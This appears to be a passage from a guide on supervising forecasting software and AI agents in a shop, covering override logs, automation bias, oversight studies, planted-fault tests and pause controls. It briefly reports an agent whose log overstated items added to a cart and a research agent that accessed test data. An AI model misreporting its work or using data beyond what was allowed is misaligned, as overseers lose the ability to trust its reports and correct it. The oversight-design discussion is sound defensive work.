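The shop can learn how much to trust such numbers by recording them. *Judgmental Adjustments to Demand Forecasts* (Davydenko, Fildes and Trapero Arenas, 2010) recommends monitoring the accuracy of people's changes and using any persistent errors to correct later forecasts. Fildes and Goodwin surveyed 149 forecasters for *Against Your Better Judgment?* and concluded that many organisations would forecast better if they followed simple principles, such as limiting changes to statistical forecasts.

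For each override, the log needs the software's original forecast, the manager's figure, the reason, the actual sales and whether the product ran out. The manager should enter the reason before the sales come in. Here is a made-up log of ten overrides. None of the products ran out, because each order included some spare stock:

| Product | Software | Manager | Sales | Stated reason | Error before | Error after |
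|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sandwiches | 60 | 40 | 38 | Office training day | 22 | 2 |
| Ice cream | 50 | 80 | 54 | Hot weather | 4 | 26 |
| Bread | 50 | 54 | 49 | Feeling | 1 | 5 |
| Strawberries | 40 | 60 | 45 | Discount | 5 | 15 |
| Sandwiches | 60 | 80 | 76 | Coach party | 16 | 4 |
| Milk | 90 | 86 | 89 | Feeling | 1 | 3 |
| Bread | 50 | 30 | 28 | Street closed | 22 | 2 |
| Ice cream | 40 | 60 | 42 | Hot weather | 2 | 18 |
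| Salads | 30 | 34 | 33 | Feeling | 3 | 1 |
| Strawberries | 40 | 36 | 37 | Feeling | 3 | 1 |

The average error was 7.9 before the overrides and 7.7 after them. Five overrides helped and five did harm, so the manager seems to add almost nothing. Splitting the log gives a different picture:

| Overrides | Number | Average error before | Average error after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upward | 6 | 5.2 | 11.5 |
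| Downward | 4 | 12.0 | 2.0 |
| Large (20 or more) | 6 | 11.8 | 11.2 |
| Small (4) | 4 | 2.0 | 2.5 |
| Event missing from the data | 3 | 20.0 | 2.7 |
| Weather or discount | 3 | 3.7 | 19.7 |
| Feeling | 4 | 2.0 | 2.5 |

If the shop judged overrides only by their direction, it might stop the manager from raising forecasts, which would lose the correct override for the coach party. Size is no better a guide, because the large overrides include the manager's best and worst. The stated reason explains most of the difference between good and bad overrides. The manager is very good at reporting events missing from the data and bad at adjusting for weather and discounts, which the software already uses.

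The shop can also calculate how much of each change to accept. Let $a$ be the manager's change to a forecast, and $e$ the change that would have made the forecast exactly right. The weight that would have minimised the squared error is

$$w = \frac{\sum a\,e}{\sum a^2}$$

For events missing from the data, $w$ is 1.0, so the tool should accept the manager's changes in full. For weather and discounts, $w$ is 0.15, so the next time the manager raises the ice cream forecast from 50 to 80 because of the heat, the tool would raise it only to about 55.

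Accepting the changes in full reduces the squared error only if $w$ is greater than one half. In this log $w$ is 0.50 overall, so accepting the overrides leaves the squared error roughly unchanged. Kesavan and colleagues derive the same condition in a different form and argue that people who really know something can still make forecasts worse, because their changes also add noise. The merchants at the spare-parts chain easily met the condition, since the published figures imply a weight of about 0.87, leaving aside a small bias.

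Three or four overrides per reason are far too few for a reliable weight. A shop with 500 products that changes 5% of its daily forecasts would collect 25 overrides a day, but one street closure could account for most of a day's overrides, so the shop should count separate events as well as overrides. Until the shop has a few dozen events, the tool could keep each weight close to the manager's overall average and adjust it gradually as evidence accumulates. The tool should also test the weights on later overrides. If several people make overrides, each can have their own weights.

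The log should include some forecasts that nobody changed. Otherwise the shop will never learn about the evenings when the manager knew the office block would be empty but didn't mention it. The tool can ask the manager about the unchanged forecasts with the largest errors.

The shop needs a small experiment to find out whether overrides raise profit. The tool could discard one override in five at random, excluding those where a mistake would be expensive, and compare the resulting waste and missed sales with those for the overrides it applied. The shop should recalculate the weights when it installs a new forecasting model, because the new model may already account for the street closure and the manager may need several weeks to notice this.

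## Designing supervision that catches errors

A manager can override only the mistakes they notice. Suppose the connection to the till fails, and the software receives zeros for three days of bread sales. It cuts the bread forecast, and the manager, who has 500 products to get through, approves the order without noticing the error. The owner still believes that somebody is checking the software.

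### Why a supervisor may catch nothing

One reason is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) describes two forms. In an error of omission, someone fails to act because the machine raised no alarm, as with the bread. In an error of commission, someone acts on wrong advice despite evidence against it, for example by ordering 80 ice creams after the forecast has changed to rain.

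Experts make such errors too. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, in which 27 radiologists rated 40 mammograms with an AI's suggestion beside each. The researchers had deliberately made 12 suggestions wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

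People can also make the opposite mistake and reject an algorithm's good advice after seeing it make mistakes, a tendency called algorithm aversion. *Advancing Cognitive Pairwise Comparisons for Human-Centric Artificial Intelligence and Data Science* (Yuen, 2026) summarises experiments from 2015 in which this aversion was strong, but people became more willing to use the algorithm if they could change its output even slightly.

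De-Arteaga and colleagues point out that researchers have mostly studied automation bias in diagnosis, where somebody could in principle know the right answer at the time, and algorithm aversion in forecasting, where even the best model will sometimes be wrong. A shop could easily have both problems. The manager may distrust the bread forecast after one bad Saturday, yet accept an agent's report that the data is clean without opening the table to check.

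Even an alert manager may not have time to check every forecast, since spending ten seconds on each of 500 would take 83 minutes an evening. According to the research that De-Arteaga and colleagues review, time pressure and complex tasks both tend to make people rely too much on a machine.

Finally, the supervisor may have nothing to check the machine's answer against. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, watched 12 employees of a technology company supervise an agent that used a web browser. One task was to put a pizza in an online shopping cart. A participant also asked for garlic puffs and fries, and the agent logged that it had added three items. The participant read the log and believed it, but the cart contained only two. Because the log itself was wrong, the participant needed to look at the cart to catch the error.

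### Wrong scores at a child-welfare hotline

De-Arteaga and colleagues studied a case in which people did resist a machine's errors. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, hotline staff decide which reports of possible child abuse or neglect to investigate. In August 2016, the county gave them a tool that scored each report from 1 to 20, using public records to predict whether the child would be the subject of another report or be placed outside the home. If the predicted risk of placement was in the top range, the tool marked the investigation as mandatory, and staff needed a supervisor's approval to skip it.

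After the launch, the county discovered that some database queries had wrongly returned zeros, so some of the scores on the screen were too high or too low. De-Arteaga and colleagues recalculated the scores and compared them with what staff had seen and done. Their data covered 11,802 reports from before and after the launch, leaving out those that staff had to investigate by law.

Staff did use the tool. They investigated about 45% of reports both before and after its introduction, but the share rose from 58% to 71% among those with a recalculated placement score high enough for a mandatory investigation. They did not follow it blindly, though:

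| Reports after the launch | Share investigated |
|---|---|
| All reports marked as mandatory | 66% |
| Reports marked as mandatory only because of the fault | 57% |
| Score of 11 to 15 on screen, recalculated score higher | Almost 60% |
| Score of 11 to 15 on screen, recalculated score the same or lower | About 30% |

The staff had heard the call, which the model did not use, and they could open the county's records, which still had the correct values where the model had received zeros. They also had experience making these decisions without a score.

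The recalculated score is only another prediction, so agreeing with it doesn't prove that the staff were right. Social workers' findings from their visits to the families are better evidence. Among investigated reports with a displayed score of 11 to 15, social workers offered services to more than half of the families whose score had been too low, and to 15% of the others. The study has no such evidence for reports that nobody investigated. It was also retrospective, so the researchers could not test which part of the arrangement had helped.

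The staff were less successful at catching scores that were too high. They still investigated 57% of the reports marked as mandatory because of the fault, though they would have investigated some of these anyway. Outside the top range, they showed little sign of discounting inflated scores. Having to get approval may have discouraged some of them from disagreeing.

The staff also don't seem to have discovered the fault. They could make a good decision about a family by giving more weight to the call than to the score, without realising that the score was wrong. De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that staff might have spotted the fault if the screen had shown the model's inputs, but that they might also have trusted those inputs and stopped checking the original records. A simple program could have compared the share of zeros in each column with the share in the training data. The shop should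 use software for such checks and save the manager's attention for questions that require outside knowledge.

### Radiologists who counted the same evidence twice

People who have extra information may not combine it well with a machine's. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026), 227 professional radiologists assessed chest X-rays from a set of 324 past patients. They estimated the probability of various conditions and said whether each needed follow-up. The researchers showed them the X-rays with an AI's predictions, the patient's clinical history, both or neither, and measured their accuracy against the combined opinion of five experienced chest radiologists.

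The AI was more accurate than 78% of the participants. Seeing its predictions moved participants' estimates 18.3% closer to the AI's but did not make them more accurate on average, and participants took 4% longer. Seeing the clinical history, which the AI did not have, reduced their errors by 4.0%. High-confidence predictions that a condition was absent helped participants, but uncertain predictions did harm.

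To explain this, Agarwal and colleagues estimated how the radiologists changed their minds. In simplified notation, their model is

$$\log O_{\text{after}} = b\,\log E + d\,\log O_{\text{own}}$$

$O_{\text{own}}$ is the radiologist's own odds that the patient has the condition, and $O_{\text{after}}$ is the odds after seeing the AI's prediction. $E$ is the strength of the AI's evidence, or how many times more likely its prediction is if the patient has the condition than if not. A perfect reasoner would use $b=d=1$ and count in $E$ only what the AI adds to their own knowledge. The radiologists' behaviour best fitted a weight of 0.26 on the AI's evidence and 0.88 on their own. It also fitted a version of $E$ that ignores any overlap between the AI's evidence and theirs, although both came largely from the same X-ray.

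Suppose 10% of patients have a condition. For one patient, the radiologist estimates 5% and the AI 30%. Taken by itself, the AI's estimate multiplies the odds by about 3.9. But if the AI is reacting to a shadow that the radiologist has already recognised as an old scar, it adds no information and the estimate should stay at 5%. A radiologist who ignores this overlap and gives the AI's evidence a weight of 0.26 would raise the estimate to 7% (keeping $d$ at 1 for simplicity). Giving it full weight would raise the estimate to 17%.

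Persuading radiologists to trust the AI more would therefore correct only one of their two mistakes, and could make the other worse. A second experiment, *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), also found that people give an AI's advice too little weight. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that, unless people can learn to avoid these mistakes, most cases should go to either a radiologist alone or the AI alone, and few to a radiologist who sees the AI's prediction. Amin and colleagues reached a similar conclusion from their theoretical model.

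The AI in the experiment dates from 2019, and a newer one might be confident more often. The five experts may also have been wrong about some patients. Still, carelessness or unfamiliarity with AI is unlikely to explain the result, since about 60% of participants had used radiology AI before, and paying some of them for accuracy made no significant difference.

This result does not necessarily contradict the hotline study. De-Arteaga and colleagues tested whether staff followed wrong scores less often than correct ones, not whether staff with the tool made better decisions than the tool would have made alone.

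### Raising trust and making it accurate

Early experiments on AutoML tools mostly tested whether people trusted them. In *AutoDS* (Wang, Andres and colleagues, 2021), 30 professional data scientists had half an hour to build a model that predicts heart disease from the records of 303 patients. Half used an AutoML tool, and half wrote code in a notebook.

| | With the AutoML tool | With a notebook |
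|---|---|---|
| Average AUROC of the final model | 0.919 | 0.899 |
| Participants who made a basic error | 0 of 15 | 7 of 15 |
| Confidence in the model, out of 5 | 2.4 | 3.3 |

The basic errors included testing the model on its own training data and reporting the wrong measure. The researchers left those seven people's scores out of the accuracy comparison. The people with the better models were less confident in them. The researchers partly attribute this to the effort the notebook users had put into their own code.

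Participants had some reason for low confidence, however. They all used data from the same 303 patients, so the difference of 0.02 might not hold for others. The tool also offered up to eight models, and the best score may be inflated because it was selected as the highest (the winner's curse). Participants who spent more time examining the candidates ended up with higher-scoring models, so close examination seemed to help. Changing the tool's code did not seem to help. Of the seven who tried, two improved the score, two submitted slightly worse models and three went back to the original.

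In *Trust in AutoML*, Drozdal, Dass and colleagues (2020) tested whether more information would raise trust. They gave 20 students screenshots of an AutoML tool's results for a task presented as approving loans. One version was the standard display, and the other added either charts of the input data or a diagram of how the tool created new features. With the extra information, average trust rose from 3.2 to 4.1 out of 5, and the number of students who would have put one of the models into use rose from 3 to 16.

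The extra information persuaded 13 more people to use a model, but it did not make the models any better. It may have corrected too much caution about good models, or it may have led people to use bad ones. The experiment did not vary the quality of the models, so we cannot tell which.

The students also sorted 27 kinds of information by their importance for trust. Performance measures came first, and how the tool had split the data into training and test sets came 24th. Yet a faulty split was one of the errors the notebook users made in the AutoDS experiment, and it can make every performance measure misleading. The information that makes people confident may therefore be quite different from the information that would show them a mistake.

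To find out whether trust is accurate, a test has to include both good and faulty results. Suppose the shop tries two screens on 100 results, 20 of which it has deliberately spoiled:

| | Screen A | Screen B |
|---|---|---|
| Good results accepted, of 80 | 78 | 74 |
| Faulty results accepted, of 20 | 18 | 8 |
| All results accepted, of 100 | 96 | 82 |
| Right decisions, of 100 | 80 | 86 |

Screen A would probably score better in a survey, because it leads the manager to accept more. Screen B catches 12 faults instead of 2, but raises four more false alarms.

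In 2026, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tested a new screen that states the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The 12 people who used it found errors faster but were not meaningfully more accurate overall. When they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right than people who missed one on the old screen. In the researchers' studies, people who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the agent's process had seemed reasonable.

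Explanations can have a similar effect. *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) examined how people check information that an AI has extracted from documents. Some had the full source text, some only the relevant passages, and some an explanation from a language model. Those given explanations checked quickly but were less likely to detect errors. Similarly, a sentence explaining why the bread forecast fell could reassure the shop's manager, while seeing three zeros beside the till receipts would reveal the problem.

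Telling people to be sceptical may not be enough either. In *Vibe Visualizing* (2026), beginners made charts with ChatGPT. Several said ChatGPT makes mistakes, but the researchers saw only three attempts to check its work.

*DiscoveryAgent* (Queen, Ciucă and colleagues, 2026) reports more encouraging results. People reviewed a research agent's work in which errors had been planted. Some had only the paper and the code, while others could also question an audit agent, a separate AI with access to the complete record of the work. The share of findings that matched planted errors was nine times as high among reviewers who could question the audit agent. In real use, audit agents also revealed that the research agent had gained access to test data while developing a model.

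This test may have gone better than the others because its reviewers could ask for evidence instead of just reading a summary. But Queen and colleagues were testing their own system, and planted errors may be easier to find than natural ones. An audit agent could also share the research agent's blind spots. In *Position*, a paper about coding agents, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) point out that tests an AI writes along with its code are not independent evidence, because the user then has to check the tests as well.

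### Human-centred AutoML and the limits of oversight rules

Lindauer, Karl and colleagues (2024) argue in *Position*, a call for human-centred AutoML, that most tools take a user's requirements at the start and return a model at the end. People often discover what they want only when they see intermediate results, so the tools should let them discuss these results and change direction. Domain experts should be able to state their goals and knowledge in ordinary language. Khuat and colleagues similarly say that automation should let people take part without requiring them to.

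Lindauer and colleagues also want explanations at several levels, because users need different things. The shop's manager wants to know why the bread forecast fell. A data scientist may want to know why the tool chose a random forest, and a researcher may want to know how sensitive the results are to each hyperparameter. This is sensible, but they treat transparency as a source of trust and cite the study by Drozdal and colleagues, which did not test whether the trust was justified. They also expect people and automation to save time together, but interruptions take time, and a manager who can't spot the errors will not get that time back.

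In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), Ben Green makes a stronger objection to relying on supervisors, arguing that such policies give a false sense of security. An agency can justify adopting a flawed algorithm by saying that a person will correct it, then avoid responsibility when that person doesn't. The hotline is a partial counterexample, because staff there did reduce the harm from wrong scores. But the county could not have known in advance that they would, and even with staff there, the fault went unnoticed for a time.

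The European Union's AI Act partly accounts for these problems. Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as appropriate, supervisors must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system safely. Under Article 26, organisations that use these systems must choose supervisors with the necessary competence, training and authority.

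Hiring and credit scoring are generally high-risk uses under the EU AI Act, but a shop's bread order is not. The rules for most high-risk uses were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026, and those for AI in regulated products such as medical devices from August 2027. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest, so organisations should check which timetable is in force.

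Article 14 does not specify what share of errors supervisors must catch. A radiologist could know about automation bias, have the authority to reject any prediction, and still count the same shadow twice. To answer Green's objection, an organisation needs evidence that its own supervisors detect errors.

### When to interrupt the manager

An interruption is worthwhile if

$$p\,q\,L > c$$

where $p$ is the chance that something is wrong, $q$ is the chance that the manager will notice and correct it, $L$ is the loss this would prevent, and $c$ is the cost of the manager's time. If $p$ is 2%, $q$ is 60% and the interruption costs £2, the tool should ask about a possible loss of £400 but not one of £50. If $q$ is close to zero, asking is pointless however large the loss. The shop then has to give the manager better information, find a different checker or limit what the software can do.

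For coding agents, Wang, Yang and colleagues recommend control points, which are moments when the agent faces a real choice and the user can still change what happens next. In the shop, the agent should stop before it changes the target, deletes records, starts using a new data source, replaces the model in use or places an order above the agreed limit. Once the agent has finished, the manager can only accept or reject the whole result, and rejecting it would waste a day's work.

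Smaller assumptions don't justify interrupting the manager each time, but several together can change the result. The tool could collect assumptions such as "treated Monday's missing sales as zero" in a short list for the manager to read once a day. It should word each one as a claim the manager can check, and link it to the original record.

### What to show before the machine's answer

For the few forecasts that the manager reviews, the tool should first show the recent sales and known events, and ask whether anything is missing. It should show the software's forecast only after the manager has answered. That way, the forecast can't influence the manager's answer, which the tool can then use to adjust the forecast.

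The order of the screens probably will not prevent double counting by itself. In one part of the radiology experiment, participants assessed every patient before seeing the AI's predictions, and their answers were among the data that revealed the double counting. Asking the manager for an adjustment based on private information is therefore safer than asking for a final number.

When the manager checks an agent's work, the original evidence should be one click away from each claim. A program can help by tracing numbers to their sources, but *Beyond fabrication* (2026), which examines papers by AI research agents, warns that finding a number somewhere in the files does not prove that it belongs to the claim. If a report says that a new model reduced waste by 12%, for example, 12% may appear in the logs as the error for milk. The paper also warns that a number the program can't trace may still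 be correct, so the tool should label such claims "not yet checked" instead of "false".

### Planting known errors

The shop can measure $q$ by planting faults and counting how many the manager finds. It should plant them in copies of the forecasts and reports, so that a missed fault never changes a real order. These are some faults it could use:

| Planted fault | Evidence that would reveal it |
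|---|---|
| Zeros in place of three days of bread sales | The till receipts |
| A public holiday in the wrong week | The calendar |
| Tomorrow's measured temperature among the inputs | The list of when each field becomes known |
| A report that counts failed test runs as poor results | The files from those runs |

The manager should know that the shop plants faults in some results, but not when. The review should also include plenty of results without planted faults, because someone who rejects everything would find every fault. After each decision, the tool should reveal any planted fault and show the evidence for it, so that the test also serves as practice.

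Suppose the manager finds 12 of 20 planted faults, or 60%, and also finds 6 real ones. If real faults are about as easy to spot as planted ones, there were probably about 10, and the manager missed about 4 of them. But with only 20 planted faults, the true detection rate could be anywhere from 36% to 81%, so there could have been between about 7 and 17 real faults.

The estimate may also be too optimistic, because people tend to look harder when they expect to find something. The shop should plant faults only rarely, continue for several months and count each type separately. If the manager spots every misplaced holiday but never a column containing future data, a program should check the columns instead. The shop should test any audit agent with the same faults, since an agent that misses the same ones as the manager adds little protection.

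The owner also has to make speaking up worthwhile. Yuen cites research by Li and Fan (2026) in which rewarding people for evaluating and correcting an algorithm's predictions reduced bias without making decisions less accurate. If the manager is blamed for every unnecessary query but not for missed faults, the manager's safest choice is to approve everything.

### Who may stop a run

Anyone in the shop who sees something wrong should be able to pause the software without asking permission. The first person to notice may be the assistant with an empty bread shelf, not the manager. At the hotline, staff needed approval to override the highest scores, and even the wrong ones led to an investigation more often than not. In the shop, a pause should instead take effect immediately, and the owner or manager should have to record the cause before restarting the software.

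Pausing the software must also cause little disruption. If it means that no bread arrives, an assistant with a vague suspicion will leave the software running. When paused, the tool should fall back on a simple order, such as one based on sales for the same weekday last week. The supplier's deadline also matters, because a pause at nine in the evening can't change an order that went out at eight.

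A tool running a long model search should save its state regularly. When Queen and colleagues found that their agent had used test data, they identified the round where it happened, restored an earlier state, fixed the flaw that had allowed it, and repeated only the affected work. Without saved states, they might have had to choose between starting again and keeping results they could not trust.

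The agent should not be able to change the pause control, the order limit or the planted faults. The shop should also test the pause every few months on an ordinary evening and check that the simple order reaches the supplier.
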